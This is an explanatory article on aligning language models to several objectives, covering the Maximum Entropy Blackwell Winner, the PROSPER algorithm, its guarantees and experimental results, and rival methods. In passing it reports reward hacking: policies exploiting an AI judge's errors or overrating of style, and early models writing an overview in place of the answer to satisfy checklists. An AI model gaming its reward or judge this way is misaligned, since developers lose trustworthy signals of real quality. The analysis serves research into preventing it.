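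The study suggests that people can prefer a blend of driving styles to the best single style. It doesn't show that R2 succeeded because of the target set, since the researchers didn't test blends chosen without one, such as equal parts of C and E.

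## The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner and the PROSPER algorithm

Finding a Blackwell winner requires finding the worst comparator for each policy considered, and the methods of Bhatia and colleagues do this by going through every response. One method shifts the policy slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two worst-case distances from the target. For d responses, the total number of distance calculations grows roughly as d². This is feasible for five driving policies, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) has about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of just 20 tokens. Training a second language model as the comparator would bring back the adversarial training that self-play was meant to avoid.

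The worst-case comparator can also be a bad policy. Suppose brevity is one of the objectives and the comparator answers every prompt with a single word. This comparator wins nearly every comparison on brevity, so any policy that writes proper answers has a worst score near zero, however good those answers are. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that an opponent who chooses both the comparator and the objective can make every policy look bad, even when some are clearly better than others.

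### A penalty on the comparator

Their solution is to charge the comparator for moving away from the reference policy. Training then aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k w_k(x)\,P^k(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The opponent picks the comparator π′ and, for each prompt, a set of objective weights that sum to one. It tries to minimize the total, but the second term grows as the comparator moves away from the reference policy. The smallest total the opponent can reach is the policy's game value, V(π). A Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner (MaxEntBW) is any policy with the highest possible V.

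The name comes from the divergence penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, this penalty is the same as rewarding the comparator for entropy, which means spreading its probability widely. The MaxEntBW itself may still produce the same response every time.

On a single prompt, the definition implies a guarantee against every comparator and on every objective:

$$P^k(\pi \succ \pi') \;\geq\; V(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

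If V is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the policy wins at least 60% of comparisons with the reference policy on every objective. If the reference produces two responses equally often and a comparator always gives one of them, the policy wins at least 53% of comparisons with that comparator. The guaranteed win rate falls as the comparator diverges further from the reference, and it reaches zero at a divergence of 6.

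Suppose the reference policy gives a one-word reply once in 10,000 times, and the trained policy wins 60% of brevity comparisons with anything longer but none with one-word replies. A comparator that always gives one-word replies has a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. At β = 0.1, its penalty is 0.92, which is more than the 0.6 it would take off the trained policy's score, so the policy's value on brevity stays at about 0.60. At β = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.18, and the value falls to 0.18. The penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy and not on its quality, so a much better response that is equally rare would be penalized just as heavily.

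Zhang and colleagues describe a MaxEntBW as a policy that is preferred to all others in its local neighbourhood, whatever the objective. This is misleading because the neighbourhood is around the reference policy, which may be far from the trained one. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the policy wins a majority of comparisons there. If A always wins on accuracy, B always wins on brevity and the reference produces each half the time, the MaxEntBW is the same 50–50 mix. A nearby policy that produces A 60% of the time beats it in 55% of comparisons on accuracy.

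Unlike the objectives in standard RLHF and the game of Munos and colleagues, this objective does not penalize the trained policy for moving away from the reference policy. To avoid strange responses that the judge overrates, a developer has to rely on starting from the reference policy and stopping training early.

### Three simplifications

As written, the problem has three players: the policy, the comparator and whoever sets the weights. Zhang and colleagues eliminate the last two.

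They start with the comparator. Fix the policy, the weights and the prompt, and write $P^w_\pi(y')$ for the policy's weighted win rate against response y′. The comparator wants to produce responses with a low $P^w_\pi$ while staying close to the reference policy. This is the same problem as reward maximisation with a KL penalty, with $-P^w_\pi$ as the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

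$$\pi'_*(y') = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp\!\big(-P^w_\pi(y')/\beta\big)}{Z(w,\pi)}, \qquad Z(w,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\big(-P^w_\pi(y')/\beta\big)\Big]$$

The worst-case comparator is the reference policy with extra probability on the responses that beat the current policy. Substituting it into the objective leaves −β log Z(w, π), so there is no need to train an opponent.

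For example, suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often. On objective 1, the current policy wins 80% of comparisons with the first response and 40% with the second. On objective 2, it wins 60% against each, so its average is 0.6 on both objectives. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and all the weight is on objective 1. The two exponentials are e⁻¹·⁶ ≈ 0.20 and e⁻⁰·⁸ ≈ 0.45, so the comparator produces the first response 31% of the time and the second 69%. The policy wins 52.4% of comparisons with this mixture, and the penalty adds 0.037, for a total of about 0.56. If all the weight is on objective 2 instead, changing the mixture would not lower the policy's win rate, so the comparator matches the reference policy and the total is 0.60.

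The next step removes the weights. For any fixed comparator, the objective is linear in the weights. The lowest of several linear functions is concave, so mixing two sets of weights gives at least the average of their values. In the example, equal weights give 0.59, which is above the midpoint of 0.56 and 0.60. A concave function on the set of possible weights has its minimum at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. The opponent can therefore just pick the objective with the lowest value, here objective 1. The choice can differ from one prompt to the next, as it must when each prompt has its own checklist. If $Z^k$ is the value of Z with all the weight on objective k, what remains is

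$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_k\; -\beta \log Z^k(\pi \mid x)\Big]$$

This formula treats all objectives alike. A developer who wanted higher scores on safety than on style could subtract a separate threshold from each objective's value before taking the minimum, and the rest of the derivation would barely change.

Only the policy is left. Each −β log Zᵏ is concave in the policy's probabilities, and so is the lowest of them, so a step-by-step search works, as it does for the ordinary Blackwell winner. The gradient, which measures how much the value rises when the policy gives a response z slightly more probability, is

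$$g(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[P^{k^*}(z \succ y')\,\exp\!\big(-P^{k^*}_\pi(y')/\beta\big)\Big]}{Z^{k^*}(\pi)}$$

where k* is the objective with the lowest value. This is simply z's win rate against the worst comparator on the worst objective. Mirror descent, a standard optimisation method for probabilities, then makes each response more likely in proportion to an exponential of its gradient:

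$$\pi_{t+1}(z) \propto \pi_t(z)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, g_t(z)\big)$$

The self-play update of Swamy and colleagues has the same form, but its comparator is the current policy. Self-play fails here because the opponent chooses an objective as well as a policy, so the two players' roles aren't interchangeable.

### Replacing the update with a regression

Nobody can apply this update to every possible response, because the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one is a sum over all of them. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, solved the same problem for ordinary rewards. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. After an exact update, any two responses z and z′ satisfy

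$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(z)}{\pi_t(z)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(z')}{\pi_t(z')}\right) = g_t(z) - g_t(z')$$

REBEL trains the model to minimize the squared difference between the two sides, with rewards in place of g. If the difference were zero for every pair, the result would be exactly the mirror descent update. DPO cancels the same constant but uses only which response won, while REBEL also uses the size of the reward gap.

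When REBEL appeared, the usual alternative was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. Gao and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time and PPO's 67%. REBEL also used less time and memory.

### The algorithm line by line

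Zhang and colleagues call their method PROSPER, short for "PReference Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics". It takes a set of prompts, a reference policy, a judge that scores pairs of responses on each objective, the penalty β, the step size η, a number of rounds T and a sample size M. The trained policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, and each round has five steps:

1. For each prompt, draw M responses from the current policy and M from the reference policy. Draw one more from each, z from the current policy and z′ from the reference.
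2. Have the judge compare each of the M current responses with each of the M reference responses on every objective. Averaging over the current responses estimates the policy's win rate against each reference response.
3. Put these win rates into the formula for −β log Zᵏ and select the objective with the lowest result.
4. On that objective, compare z and z′ with each of the M reference responses. Average the results, giving more weight to reference responses that did well against the current policy. This gives an estimate of g for z and another for z′.
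5. Adjust the model by regression, so that the change in the log-odds of z against z′ is as close as possible to η times the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose M is 2 and the reference samples are the two responses in the example above. PROSPER selects objective 1 and gives the samples weights of 0.31 and 0.69. Suppose also that on this objective z beats the first sample 90% of the time and the second 30%, while z′ beats them 50% and 60% of the time. Although z has the higher plain average, 0.60 to 0.55, z′ has the higher weighted average, 0.57 to 0.49, because it does better against the response that the current policy beats less often. With η = 1, the regression target is a reduction of about 8% in the odds of z relative to z′. Their performance on objective 2 doesn't affect this round.

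Zhang and colleagues use M = 2 in their experiments. With five objectives, step 2 would then take 20 comparisons per prompt and step 4 another four. With M = 10, the total would be 520, and researchers often query the judge several times per comparison.

Sampling only two reference responses makes the opponent weaker than the formula suggests. The estimated comparator can only shift weight between those two, so at most it picks the better one, however small β is. If 5% of reference responses have a quality that would beat the current policy, then about 90% of the time neither sampled response has it.

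The choice of objective is noisy too. Suppose the policy's true values are 0.5 on one objective and 0.6 on another, and single comparisons typically vary by 0.25 around these values. With four independent comparisons on each objective, PROSPER would select the wrong objective nearly 30% of the time. In practice, the four comparisons share responses, which usually makes the averages even noisier.

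### How the choice of β changes the winner

The penalty β determines how far the comparator can move from the reference policy. The table shows the same calculation for the two reference responses with other values of β.

| β | Value on objective 1 | Value on objective 2 | Comparator's weights on objective 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.407 | 0.600 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
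| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.600 | 0.31 and 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.48 and 0.52 |

As β shrinks, the value approaches the policy's lowest win rate against any response that the reference policy can produce. If the reference gives every response some probability, the MaxEntBW approaches an ordinary Blackwell winner. As β grows, the comparator approaches the reference policy itself, and the value approaches the plain average. For fairly large β, the value is roughly

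$$\text{average win rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{variance of the win rate}}{2\beta}$$

where both the average and the variance are over reference responses. The method therefore marks down a policy that does well against some reference responses and badly against others. On objective 1 the variance is 0.04, so at β = 0.5 the formula gives 0.56. If the policy's win rate on objective 2 were a steady 0.58, PROSPER would select objective 1 for β below about 1 and objective 2 above that.

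With a very large β, the method can no longer represent cycles, because each response then has a single score on each objective, its win rate against the reference policy. Take the uneven cycle in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. If the reference produces all three equally often, the MaxEntBW for a very large β always produces A, as a fully optimised reward-based policy would, and loses to C 70% of the time. As β approaches zero, the MaxEntBW approaches the von Neumann mixture, which produces A 1/7 of the time, B 2/7 and C 4/7.

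The MaxEntBW also depends on β in the earlier example with a helpful response H, a safe response S and a compromise M. If the reference policy is uniform, the MaxEntBW always produces M when β is below about 0.19. When β is above about 0.32, it produces H and S half the time each. This mixture scores 0.52 against the reference policy on both objectives, compared with 0.47 for M, but it does worse against its worst comparator.

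Even with β fixed, the winner depends on the reference policy. In the two-response conflict, where A always wins on accuracy and B on brevity, if the reference produces A 90% of the time, the MaxEntBW matches the reference for a very large β. It produces A 89% of the time at β = 0.5, 71% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.5, the policy would win only 6% of brevity comparisons with a comparator that always produces B, but that comparator is too far from the reference to have much effect on the winner. A reference policy that neglects one objective can therefore produce a MaxEntBW that neglects it too.

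### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, at least one of the policies PROSPER has produced comes close to the best possible game value. If π̂ is that policy and π* is a MaxEntBW, their Theorem 4.2 says that

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + \sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

The first term shrinks with more rounds, while the second depends on how well the regression works. The theorem assumes that in every round, the regression's average squared error is at most ε over pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference. This means the policy that training finds must fit the gradient differences to within that error, which is a stronger assumption than Zhang and colleagues' explanation that some policy in the class can fit them.

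C is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which π* makes any response more likely than the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces a response 1% of the time and π* produces it 50% of the time, C is at least 50. Coverage matters because the regression is fit only to responses from the current and reference policies, so its errors on other responses could be large. Gao and colleagues give a bound of the same form for ordinary rewards.

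The argument relies on concavity. In each round, the gap between V(π*) and the current policy's value is at most the difference between the two policies' win rates against that round's comparator, on that round's objective. Mirror descent keeps the average of these differences small, so the gap must be small in at least one round. The theorem doesn't identify which round, and the final policy need not be the best one.

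The two-response conflict shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference produces A 90% of the time, β is 0.1, η is 1 and every update is exact. The policy also starts at 90% A, where brevity is its worst objective, so the first three updates lower A's share to 85%, 77% and 67%. Accuracy is then the worst objective, so the next update raises the share back to 77%. From then on the policy alternates between 77% and 67%, on either side of the MaxEntBW's 71%. A smaller step size would bring it closer to 71%.

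The guarantee is weak in practice. In the proof, the second term is √(10Cε). With C = 100, it falls to 0.1 only when ε is 0.00001, which is a typical error of 0.003 in the difference between two win rates. C could also be far higher than 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy in standard RLHF makes a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference does, or about seven times at β = 0.5. A MaxEntBW has no such limit, because the objective doesn't penalise the trained policy. It might always produce one long response that the reference almost never writes, which would make C so large that the bound is useless.

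The proof also assumes that training starts from a uniform policy over all possible responses, but PROSPER starts from the reference policy. With a uniform start, the first term is proportional to the square root of ln|𝒴|/T, where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses. For responses of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, getting this term below 0.1 could take about ten million rounds. Starting from the reference policy replaces ln|𝒴| with at most ln C, so with C = 100 about 1,800 rounds would be enough.

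A larger gap between theory and practice is that the assumption uses the exact gradient, while the algorithm estimates it from M samples. Training on many prompts can average out random errors, but not a systematic bias, which would have to count toward ε.

There may be several MaxEntBWs. For example, if the judge treats two paraphrases identically, the winner can split its probability between them in any way. The theorem applies to any MaxEntBW, and all of them have the same game value, so we can use the one with the smallest coverage coefficient. But we can't tell from the theorem which MaxEntBW training will approach.

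### Pessimism about the judge

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) had already used the formula for the worst comparator to stop a policy from exploiting a preference model's errors on unfamiliar responses. They judge the policy by the least favourable preference function that still fits the data. The set of possible preference functions plays the same role as the list of objectives in PROSPER.

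Gupta and colleagues show that this kind of pessimism can backfire. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂ in the data, but there are no comparisons with y₃. A pessimistic method has to allow for the possibility that y₃ beats y₁, so the comparator can play y₃ and win. The policy's best protection is to produce y₃ half the time, even though its quality is unknown. This is the same conflict as between A and B, with two possible preference functions in place of two objectives. If the comparator can only use responses that the data cover well, the best policy always produces y₁. Gupta and colleagues approximate this restriction with a KL penalty on the comparator. They restrict it because the data contain little information about rare responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues can query their AI judge about any response and restrict the comparator to limit its power.

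The P3O algorithm also penalises the trained policy, but it still trains the preference model as the policy's opponent. There are infinitely many possible preference functions, so P3O can't find the worst one by comparing a few numbers, as PROSPER does with its objectives.

The two methods also handle the logarithm in −β log Z differently. Gupta and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a sample average gives biased gradients. They avoid this with a variational bound, which replaces the worst comparator with a more convenient one. The bound is never below the true value, whichever comparator is used. In the example with two reference responses, the true value on objective 1 is 0.56, and the bound is 0.60 when the reference policy is the comparator. Training can therefore raise the bound without raising the true value. P3O uses a moving average of past policies as the comparator, while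 PROSPER keeps the logarithm and its biased gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also test a simplified PROSPER that always compares responses with the reference policy, which is equivalent to an infinite β, and they relate this variant to this bound. The variant lacks P3O's moving average and adversarial preference model, so comparing PROSPER with it can't show whether PROSPER is better than P3O.

P3O's results are relevant to whether PROSPER needs a penalty on the trained policy. On a summarisation task, P3O's summaries stayed about as long as the preferred ones in the data, while those from DPO, REINFORCE (a standard reward-based method) and a third method grew much longer. Yet P3O moved further from the reference policy than REINFORCE did. Distance from the reference is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy exploits its judge. However, PROSPER's minimum over objectives gives less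 protection than P3O's pessimism, because a single judge scores every objective. If that judge overrates long answers on every checklist item, the lowest score will also be too high.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) addresses errors in the preferences more directly. An adversary can change the preference probabilities within a fixed budget, and the policy maximises its worst-case win rate over these changes. The practical version is a game with four players, and the paper proves that its algorithm converges when each response's probability can change separately. The method covers uncertainty about one set of preferences. A developer could in principle allow such errors on each of PROSPER's objectives, but the opponent would then do more than pick one item from a short list, and the problem might no longer reduce to a single player.

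## What the PROSPER experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested PROSPER by fine-tuning two small open-weight chat models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The prompts came from WildChecklists, a dataset of real user instructions and checklists that Viswanathan and colleagues introduced in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Each checklist item is one objective. Every checklist also includes the same general item, on whether the response sticks to the request and suits the context. Viswanathan's group added it because some models in early runs learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

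The judge, Qwen3-14B, grades each pair of responses ten times per item, five in each order. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it agreed fairly well with their own judgements. Each prompt gets eight responses, four for estimating the worst objective and the comparator and four for training. The training responses form six pairs per prompt. Pairs from all prompts are pooled, and the regression uses only those with the largest gaps in estimated gradient. The procedure runs for two rounds. Grading takes over 90% of the computing time, about 50 hours per round on 16 H100 GPUs.

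### The baseline and the ablations

The main baseline is reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), the method that Viswanathan and colleagues built WildChecklists for. Its reward is the weighted average of checklist scores described in the first section. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, produces the scores by grading two responses to each prompt 25 times on each checklist item. RLCF keeps the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one item, then trains on them with DPO, treating the response with the higher reward as the preferred one.

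One WildChecklists prompt asks how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. Its checklist includes explaining the effects (importance weight 100) and being concise (weight 75). Suppose one response scores 20 points higher than another on the explanation, 20 points lower on conciseness and the same on everything else. RLCF scores the first response about one point higher overall. PROSPER doesn't use the importance weights. If conciseness is the current policy's worst objective on this prompt, it uses only the conciseness comparisons, which probably favour the shorter response.

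In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, RLCF was the only method that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. Its advantage was clearest on detailed instructions. It raised the score on InFoBench, which measures how many of a prompt's requirements a response meets, from 78.1 to 84.1. But DPO with preferences from an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did better on general chat, scoring 55.1 on Arena-Hard and 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 54.6 and 36.2 for RLCF. Zhang and colleagues use these two benchmarks as their main tests but include no baseline trained on an off-the-shelf reward model, so they do not compare PROSPER with the strongest known rival.

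The experiments also include two simplified versions of PROSPER. PROSPER-JC, for "joint check", gives the judge the whole checklist and asks for one overall verdict, so there is only one objective. PROSPER-VB, for "variational bound", keeps the items separate but always uses the reference policy as the comparator.

### Chat benchmarks

On both benchmarks, a judge compares the model's responses with those of a fixed opponent. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of Viswanathan and colleagues. AI judges tend to prefer long responses, so AlpacaEval also has a score that adjusts for length, and Arena-Hard has one that adjusts for length and formatting.

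| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| 7B, RLCF | 42.6 | 45.0 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| 7B, PROSPER-JC | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| 7B, PROSPER-VB | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B, PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |
| 3B, before training | 20.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 12.8 |
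| 3B, RLCF | 22.8 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 11.6 |
| 3B, PROSPER-JC | 22.9 | 23.4 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| 3B, PROSPER-VB | 25.1 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
| 3B, PROSPER | 26.0 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 20.9 |

PROSPER clearly improved both models on AlpacaEval, by 18 points at 7B and 12 at 3B, and most of the gain remains after adjusting for length. On Arena-Hard, the 7B model's raw score rose by 6.8 points but its style-controlled score rose by only 1.9, so much of the gain probably came from longer or more heavily formatted responses. Style control made little difference at 3B.

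The results for PROSPER-JC are hard to interpret. At 7B, a single verdict on the whole checklist worked as well on AlpacaEval as separate verdicts on each item, and slightly better after adjusting for length. At 3B, PROSPER-JC barely improved on the original model, but its length-controlled score fell from 12.8 to 7.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the 3B results as similar to those at 7B, but that isn't true of this variant. Separate objectives may matter more for smaller models, or one training run may have gone badly.

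Repeated runs would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues list a single random seed and give no error bars. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the sampling error on a score near 50 is about 2 points, more than PROSPER's 1.6-point lead over PROSPER-VB at 7B. It is more encouraging that PROSPER beat PROSPER-VB on all eight scores in the table, but those scores come from only two pairs of trained models, and an unusually good or bad run would affect all four of a model's scores.

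Zhang and colleagues also used Arena-Hard to decide how many training pairs to keep, so PROSPER's scores on it are probably somewhat inflated. PROSPER and PROSPER-JC tie at 7B on AlpacaEval, which is a fairer test. The published settings omit the penalty β and the step size η, which makes the results harder to reproduce because β can change which policy is best.

### Win rates under the training judge

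Zhang and colleagues also compared the 7B models directly on 500 held-out prompts. Qwen3-14B picked a winner on each checklist item, and they averaged the results over items and then over prompts. PROSPER won about three quarters of its comparisons with the original model and about two thirds of those with RLCF. It also beat both of its simplified versions.

These margins are much too large to be sampling error, but they come from the same judge that supplied the training signal. If Qwen3-14B overrates some style of writing, PROSPER will have learned that style, which inflates its win rate. The benchmark scores are better evidence of quality because they come from a different judge, although two AI judges can share a bias.

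PROSPER trains on each prompt's worst objective, but the win rates average over all the items, so they also don't measure what PROSPER is meant to improve. A policy that wins 95% of comparisons on four items and loses every comparison on the fifth would average 76%, about the same as PROSPER's result against the original model. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lowest win rate on any item, so their results don't show whether PROSPER protects the weakest objective better than a weighted average would.

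### Effects on other abilities

Five further benchmarks test whether the training harmed other abilities. PROSPER changed scores on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) by about half a point or less. Scores changed more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

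| Model | IFEval, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | IFEval, 3B | TruthfulQA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 68.4 | 59.7 | 64.6 |
| RLCF | 67.8 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| PROSPER-JC | 69.9 | 65.6 | 53.2 | 61.7 |
| PROSPER-VB | 73.8 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| PROSPER | 69.5 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 62.2 |

TruthfulQA scores fell by 2 to 3 points for every method at both model sizes, so the cause is probably something the methods share, such as training on AI feedback about chat responses, rather than the Blackwell winner. PROSPER's 1.7-point drop on IFEval at 7B could be chance, since Viswanathan and colleagues saw moderate variation on this benchmark among their own trained models and treated small differences as noise.

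Zhang and colleagues take PROSPER's overall stability as a sign that training against an adversary did not make the model overly conservative. The chat scores are better evidence, because four of these five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which don't measure how cautiously a model writes.

### What the comparisons can isolate

The RLCF results at 7B are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues say they evaluated the checkpoint released by Viswanathan and colleagues, but their appendix gives that checkpoint different scores from those in the RLCF row of the main comparison, so the row seems to come from a rebuilt version. The two versions are within a point of each other on three of the four chat scores, but on length-controlled AlpacaEval the released checkpoint scored 28.1 and the apparent rebuild 17.2, compared with 25.3 for the original model. On this measure, PROSPER leads the released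 checkpoint by 9.5 points and the apparent rebuild by 20.4.

The reported results also seem to contain a copying error. Both versions of RLCF have the same IFEval score, 67.83, and the same average over the five other benchmarks, 71.67, although their remaining scores differ. RLCF's five scores in the main comparison average 71.30, not 71.67.

Even with the right checkpoint, comparing PROSPER with RLCF doesn't isolate the effect of the Blackwell winner, because the methods differ in other ways. RLCF scores responses separately and trains on one fixed set of them with DPO. PROSPER compares responses in pairs, collects new ones in its second round and uses the REBEL regression. The two methods also filter pairs differently. Zhang and colleagues say the optimiser and the pairwise judge matter less than how the methods combine objectives, but they don't test this at 7B. At 3B, they rebuilt RLCF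 with REBEL, which removes one difference, and PROSPER still led by 9.6 points on AlpacaEval.

Comparing PROSPER with PROSPER-JC doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for combining objectives either, because the two differ in two ways. In PROSPER, the judge grades each item separately, and training uses only the worst one. Separate grading could help on its own, since narrow questions may be easier for a judge to answer. A useful control would keep the separate grades but average them, with everything else the same.

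The comparison between PROSPER and PROSPER-VB comes closest to testing whether handling cycles helps. PROSPER-VB uses a fixed comparator and can't represent cycles within an objective, so any benefit from handling them should appear in PROSPER's lead over it. That lead is between 0.6 and 4.2 points at 7B and about 1 point at 3B. But PROSPER could also lead when there are no cycles, because its comparator gives more weight to the reference responses that are hardest to beat.

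There are also reasons to doubt that these runs could do much about cycles. Within a round, PROSPER gives each training response one number, its weighted win rate against two reference responses on the worst objective, so the resulting ranking can't be cyclic. PROSPER adapts to a cycle by changing the comparator as the policy changes, which can happen only once in two rounds. Even on favourable assumptions, the theory in the previous section requires about 1,800 rounds for a reasonable guarantee.

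Zhang and colleagues did not compare results on prompts with and without cycles. If handling cycles explains the gains, PROSPER's lead over PROSPER-VB should be larger on prompts where the judge's preferences are cyclic, and especially on those without a Condorcet winner.

The experiments also lack a self-play baseline, such as Nash-MD or SPPO, trained on the average of the item-level preferences. Self-play can handle cycles in that average but doesn't optimize for the worst objective. If it did as well as PROSPER, the added complexity of handling several objectives would be hard to justify.

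### A later re-implementation

A separate project provides results for each objective. The Hugging Face account promotion released *Qwen3-8B-PROSPER-baseline*, a version of PROSPER trained on the newer Qwen3-8B, as a baseline for the project's own method, Nash Bargaining Preference Optimization (NBPO). NBPO trains for a compromise between the objectives instead of focusing on the worst one, and its results come from the same account's *Qwen3-8B-NBPO*. The table gives each model's advantage over the reference policy (apparently its win rate minus one half) on 100 held-out prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

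| Objective | PROSPER | NBPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.040 | +0.072 |
| Truthfulness | −0.002 | +0.018 |
| Honesty | +0.016 | +0.043 |
| Instruction following | +0.017 | +0.031 |
| Average | +0.018 | +0.041 |

promotion points out that PROSPER was the only method tested that left an objective worse off than under the reference policy. That would be an awkward result for a method that focuses on the worst objective, but the loss on truthfulness is only 0.0016. If results typically vary by 0.2 from one prompt to the next, the sampling error with 100 prompts is about 0.02, so this loss can't be distinguished from zero. NBPO's lead of 0.02 on truthfulness could easily be chance too. The comparison also comes from the developers of NBPO, who selected its step size and training budget using the quantity that NBPO itself maximises.

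*NBPO HelpSteer2 four-objective panel*, another test from the same project, has a better design. Every method uses the same prompts, responses and judge comparisons, and only the weights on the objectives differ. Two AI judges that played no part in training evaluate the results on 500 held-out prompts. With a single seed, NBPO won 58.2% of comparisons with the reference policy on average but only 47.1% on its worst objective. No PROSPER result accompanies these figures. Running PROSPER in the same way, with several seeds, would show whether training on the worst objective raises the win rate on that objective.

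## Trade-offs against other ways of combining objectives

The PROSPER experiments don't settle whether a developer with several objectives should aim for a Blackwell winner, because there are simpler ways to combine objectives that take less compute. Most of these methods first fit a reward to each objective, which discards any cycles before training starts. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of nearly all earlier work on combining objectives. The methods also differ in ways that matter even when there are no cycles.

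### Weighted sums and worst-off groups

Developers with several rewards usually maximise a weighted sum of them. If every weight is positive, no other policy can beat the result on one objective while matching it on the rest, since that policy would have a higher sum. This guarantee still allows the policy to do badly on one objective. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another the reverse. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the best policy always produces the unsafe response. A developer could instead average win rates across objectives and find the von Neumann winner by self-play. This method handles cyclic preferences, but it can also produce a policy that does badly on one objective.

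Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximise the average reward of whichever group of users is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method needs pairwise comparisons that identify the user who made them. To group users, it alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward model to its users. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

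Each group's reward follows the Bradley–Terry model, so a single group can't have cyclic preferences, but the whole population can. In Condorcet's example of three equal groups, suppose each group has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for its first, second and third choices. For any response, the three groups' rewards add up to 3, so the worst-off group can average at most 1. Only the equal mixture of A, B and C, which is also the von Neumann winner, achieves this.

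Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of each group's preferences by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller and its tastes more unusual. They tested this with GPT-4 simulating users with two opposed tastes. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. A policy trained on this reward won 45 or 46% of comparisons with the original model when judged by the minority's tastes. The max-min policy won 56 to 60%, and the majority did no worse under it. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so its sampling error is about 7 points, but all three pairs of groups showed the same pattern.

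Adding 3 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. A developer who compares rewards across groups therefore has to choose a common zero point, and that choice affects the policy. Win rates avoid this problem because 1/2 means a tie on every objective.

### A target set for rewards

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set the zero point by assuming that some baseline policy has the same average reward on every objective. They then apply Blackwell's idea of a target set to a policy's average rewards, after subtracting the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. A vector of rewards z is acceptable if

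$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \geq c$$

where the α's are weights that add up to one, c is the required level and p, which is at most 1, controls how far a high reward can offset a low one. With equal weights, rewards of 4 and 1 count as 2.5 when p is 1, which is the ordinary average. They count as 2.25 when p is 0.5, and as 1, the lower of the two, when p is minus infinity. Weighted sums and worst-case rewards are therefore the two ends of one family.

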